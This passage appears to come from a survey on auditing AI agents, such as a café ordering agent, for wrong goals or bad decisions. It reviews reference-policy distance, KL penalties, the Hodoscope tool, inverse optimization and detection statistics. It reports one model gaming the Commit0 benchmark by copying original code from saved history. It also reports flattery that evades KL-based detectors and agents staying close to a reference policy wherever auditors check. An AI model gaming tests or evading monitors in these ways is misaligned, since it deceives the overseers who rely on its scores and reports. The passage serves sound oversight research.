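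For insulin treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues treat the patient's health as the true goal and cost as the flawed one. Pan and colleagues do the opposite, taking the view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. A policy that spends more on insulin to reduce the patient's risk would therefore count as misbehaving in Pan and colleagues' study and as doing well in Laidlaw and colleagues' study, even though its distance from the trusted policy would be the same.

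For an agent that runs a café, a state could include the stock levels, the bank balance and the number of unanswered complaints. The auditor could compare how often each state occurs under the agent with how often it occurs in a simulation of the reference policy. But the distance between the two becomes large only after the harm has happened, so the auditor has to look for irreversible harm in simulations.

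#### Exploits that leave a small trace

The KL penalty used in training language models also measures distance from a reference policy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, criticise its use as a detector because it reduces all changes to one number and ignores their direction. A model can exploit its reward, for example by adopting a flattering tone, while barely increasing this number.

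Suppose the earlier model flatters the user in 1% of its replies and the new one does so in every reply, with nothing else changed. The KL divergence is ln(1 / 0.01), about 4.6 per reply. If another model never flatters anyone but chooses slightly different words, adding 0.01 for each of 500 tokens, its divergence is 5. A detector would rate the harmless change as slightly more suspicious. Measuring states might not help, because Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two kinds of penalty are equivalent in the usual training of chatbots. Their result depends on strict assumptions that an agent acting in the outside world would often break.

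An agent that knows the reference policy can also stay close to it wherever the auditor checks. This is one reason Pan and colleagues want detectors that still work when a policy is optimising against them.

### Comparing groups of agents

An auditor without a trusted policy can compare agents with each other. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a tool that does this and leaves the verdict to people. It splits each agent's work into single actions, and a language model summarises each action without the details of the particular task. The tool then places the summaries on a map, with similar actions close together, and calculates for each point

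difference = density of one group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

A person looks at the areas where the difference is largest and decides whether the actions there are acceptable.

The tool uncovered a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from software projects and asks agents to rewrite it. The original code was still in each project's saved history. On the map, the model MiniMax-M2.5 had an unusual cluster of actions that searched this history, and a closer look showed it was copying the original code. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12.5 percentage points.

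A list of forbidden actions written in advance could easily have omitted this, because programmers often look at a project's history for good reasons. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it called the action "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after it was given a report describing it.

The tool also saves reviewers time. In three sets of agent records, a reviewer following its suggested order would reach the first confirmed case of misbehaviour after about 1, 4 and 3 actions, against about 6, 91 and 29 in random order. Without the comparison between groups, the figures were 1, 62 and 4, so that comparison accounts for only part of the saving.

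Zhong and colleagues point out that many differences between groups are just different strategies. The method can also miss a fault that every group shares. If a café chain uses the same model in all its shops and the model over-orders everywhere, no shop will stand out. The auditor could include the reference rule's orders, or those of shops with human managers, as another group.

Wang and colleagues describe a related method in which a language model compares several runs at once, some of them harmless. The model detects subtle exploits that it misses when it sees each run alone.

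### Actions that no reasonable strategy would include

Any measure of distance from a trusted policy penalises unusual strategies, including good ones. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by flagging only actions that "no reasonable strategy would produce".

In their test, an agent explores a grid without knowing what the cells contain. Some cells hold tasks, and the agent can complete certain tasks only after others. At each step, the researchers list the useful destinations, which are the unexplored cells next to explored ones and any known tasks that are ready to complete. Once the final task is ready, it is the only useful destination. They count a move as an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination.

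With several destinations, an agent could walk back and forth forever and always be approaching one of them. The researchers therefore also keep a count since the last progress:

waste = loops closed + extra crossings + extra visits

The third and later crossings of the same passage count as extra, as do the third and later visits to the same cell. Walking into a dead end and back adds nothing to this count, because the agent crosses each passage only twice. When the agent walks around a block of four cells, the last step is an error because it closes a loop.

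Park and colleagues tested 13 models. The logarithm of the exploration error rate explained about 95% of the variation in success, while errors in using what the agent already knew explained less than 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but Gemini explored more in the second half of its runs. An auditor who used one as the reference policy would have recorded many departures by the other, none of which prevented it from finishing the task.

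A café's auditor could use similar rules. Whatever a missed sale is worth, it is almost always a mistake to order more fresh rolls than the café has ever sold in a day. It is also almost always a mistake to pay more for the same flour with the same delivery date. Such actions usually indicate bad decisions, although repeatedly overpaying one supplier could also serve another goal.

*Failing to Explore* (2026) gives clear examples of language models making bad decisions while pursuing the right goal. The models consistently did worse than simple programs that explore for a while and then use the best option found. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had to find the highest point of a hidden landscape in a limited number of tries. It often settled on a lower peak early and spent most of its remaining tries nearby. Its choices would have been far from a simple program's, even though it was also looking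 for the highest point.

#### Distance from random play

A second reference policy can help identify chance errors. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models play the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. They measured how far the models' moves were from optimal play and from a random choice among the legal moves.

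An agent that is far from optimal play but close to random play is probably guessing. As the number of discs grew, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 moved further from both optimal and random play because they were stuck in loops. With eight discs, they repeated, about 40% of the time, a sequence of moves they had already tried. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, and both models are now old, but the result shows that an agent can be far from both references without having a different goal.

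### Finding the goal that fits the decisions

An auditor can also apply inverse optimization to the agent's decisions, which *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) describes as inferring an objective under which the observed decisions are optimal or nearly optimal.

For the newsvendor problem, the auditor can run the formula in reverse. If F(Q) is the probability that demand is at most the order Q, the order is optimal for someone who thinks that

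cost of a missed sale / cost of a leftover = F(Q) / (1 − F(Q))

Suppose two agents order three products, each with a mean demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The company's own cost ratios for the products are 1, 4 and 19.

| Company's ratio | Best order | Agent A's order | Ratio implied by A | Agent B's order | Ratio implied by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 127 | 10 | 140 | 43 |
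| 4 | 117 | 139 | 38 | 140 | 43 |
| 19 | 133 | 151 | 185 | 140 | 43 |

Agent A responds to the costs, but it orders as if a missed sale cost about ten times what the company thinks. It does so consistently, which suggests that it has a different goal. Agent B ignores the costs, as Gemini nearly did in the inventory experiments. It may be adding 40 to average demand, or it may be trying to run out on only 2% of days, whatever the product. Both explanations fit all three orders. Many objectives can explain the same behaviour, which Dong considers a central problem in inverse optimization.

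The auditor can separate these two explanations by testing a product with steadier demand. If the standard deviation is 10, an agent that adds 40 will still order 140, while one that limits stockouts to 2% of days will order about 120.

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the method to sequences of decisions. The auditor lists features that might affect the agent's decisions, such as cost, delay and complaints. An algorithm searches for weights on these features that make each of the agent's actions at least as good as the alternatives, taking later consequences into account. If no weights explain every action, the algorithm allows exceptions but penalizes them. Wang and colleagues mention IR3, a system that uses a form of inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the reward a language model seems to have learned.

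An agent's bad decisions can distort the goal inferred from them. Suppose a delivery agent chooses a 60 km route and arrives 20 minutes late, when a 50 km route would have made it only 15 minutes late. The chosen route is worse on both counts, so no positive weights on distance and delay can make it the best. Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, notes that existing methods produce compromise weights in such cases. Kitaoka's method instead searches for weights under which the best decision beats the agent's on every count. This should give a more useful estimate of the goal when the agent pursues it badly. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the method was better than earlier ones at predicting decisions that beat the observed ones.

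#### Traits without a correct value

Sometimes the company hasn't stated a goal precisely enough for any choice to be wrong. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) measure how models make trade-offs in such cases. To test patience, they ask a model to choose between $100 now and a larger sum later, and find the interest rate that best fits the model's choices. A model that turns down $104 in a year but accepts $106 has an implied rate of roughly 4% to 6%.

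Separate estimates of the rate for waits of one month, six months, one year and five years let an auditor see whether a model is equally patient over all of them. No particular rate is correct, but a café owner would want to know an agent's rate before letting it decide whether to buy an oven or rent one. Rewording the prompt in 36 ways had little effect on the patience scores.

Fish and colleagues also check whether a model's choices reflect a preference. A reliability score measures how consistent the choices are, and a competency score measures how well the model does when it has only one goal. In one test, an agent assigns workers to tasks and must balance the company's revenue against equal pay. Paying everyone equally costs about 30% of the revenue. The agent also does the task with each goal alone. If it does well at both, the balance it chooses between them probably reflects a preference,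 but if it fails at both, it may be unable to act on any preference. Newer models generally scored higher on reliability and competency.

An auditor can separate a wrong goal from a bad decision by repeating the case and telling the agent to minimise expected cost alone. Suppose a café's agent orders 150 rolls when the cost-minimising order is 117. If it orders 117 on the repeat, it can do the calculation, and it probably ordered the 33 extra rolls to serve some other goal. If it still orders 150, it may not know how to calculate the best order.

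### How long a small loss can stay hidden

Suppose a model update makes an agent's decisions cost 2% more than the reference policy's on average. The daily difference between the two costs has a standard deviation of 10%, so the extra cost is hard to see on a single day. The auditor wants a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the extra cost (the test's power).

After n decisions, the average difference has a standard error of 10% / √n. For 5% false alarms, the alarm threshold has to be 1.645 standard errors above zero. For 90% power, the true loss has to be another 1.282 standard errors above the threshold. Therefore

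2 = (1.645 + 1.282) × 10 / √n

n = (2.927 × 10 / 2)² ≈ 214

A café that orders once a day would need about seven months to collect 214 decisions. A loss of 1% would take four times as long to detect, or more than two years. Scoring both orders against the same customers would reduce the number of decisions needed from 214 to 54 if it halved the standard deviation to 5%. A chain with 20 cafés could collect 214 decisions in 11 days, which would be enough if daily differences were independent across cafés.

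The calculation assumes that the auditor tests once, after all 214 decisions. Testing every day against the same threshold would raise the false alarm rate well above 5%, so daily monitoring needs a stricter threshold. The auditor should also count only decisions made after the update, because including earlier good decisions would dilute the loss.

Rare, large losses need a separate check. The same 2% average could come from one decision in 100 that costs three times what it should. A sample of 214 decisions would have about a 12% chance of containing no such decision, in which case the agent would look as good as the reference.
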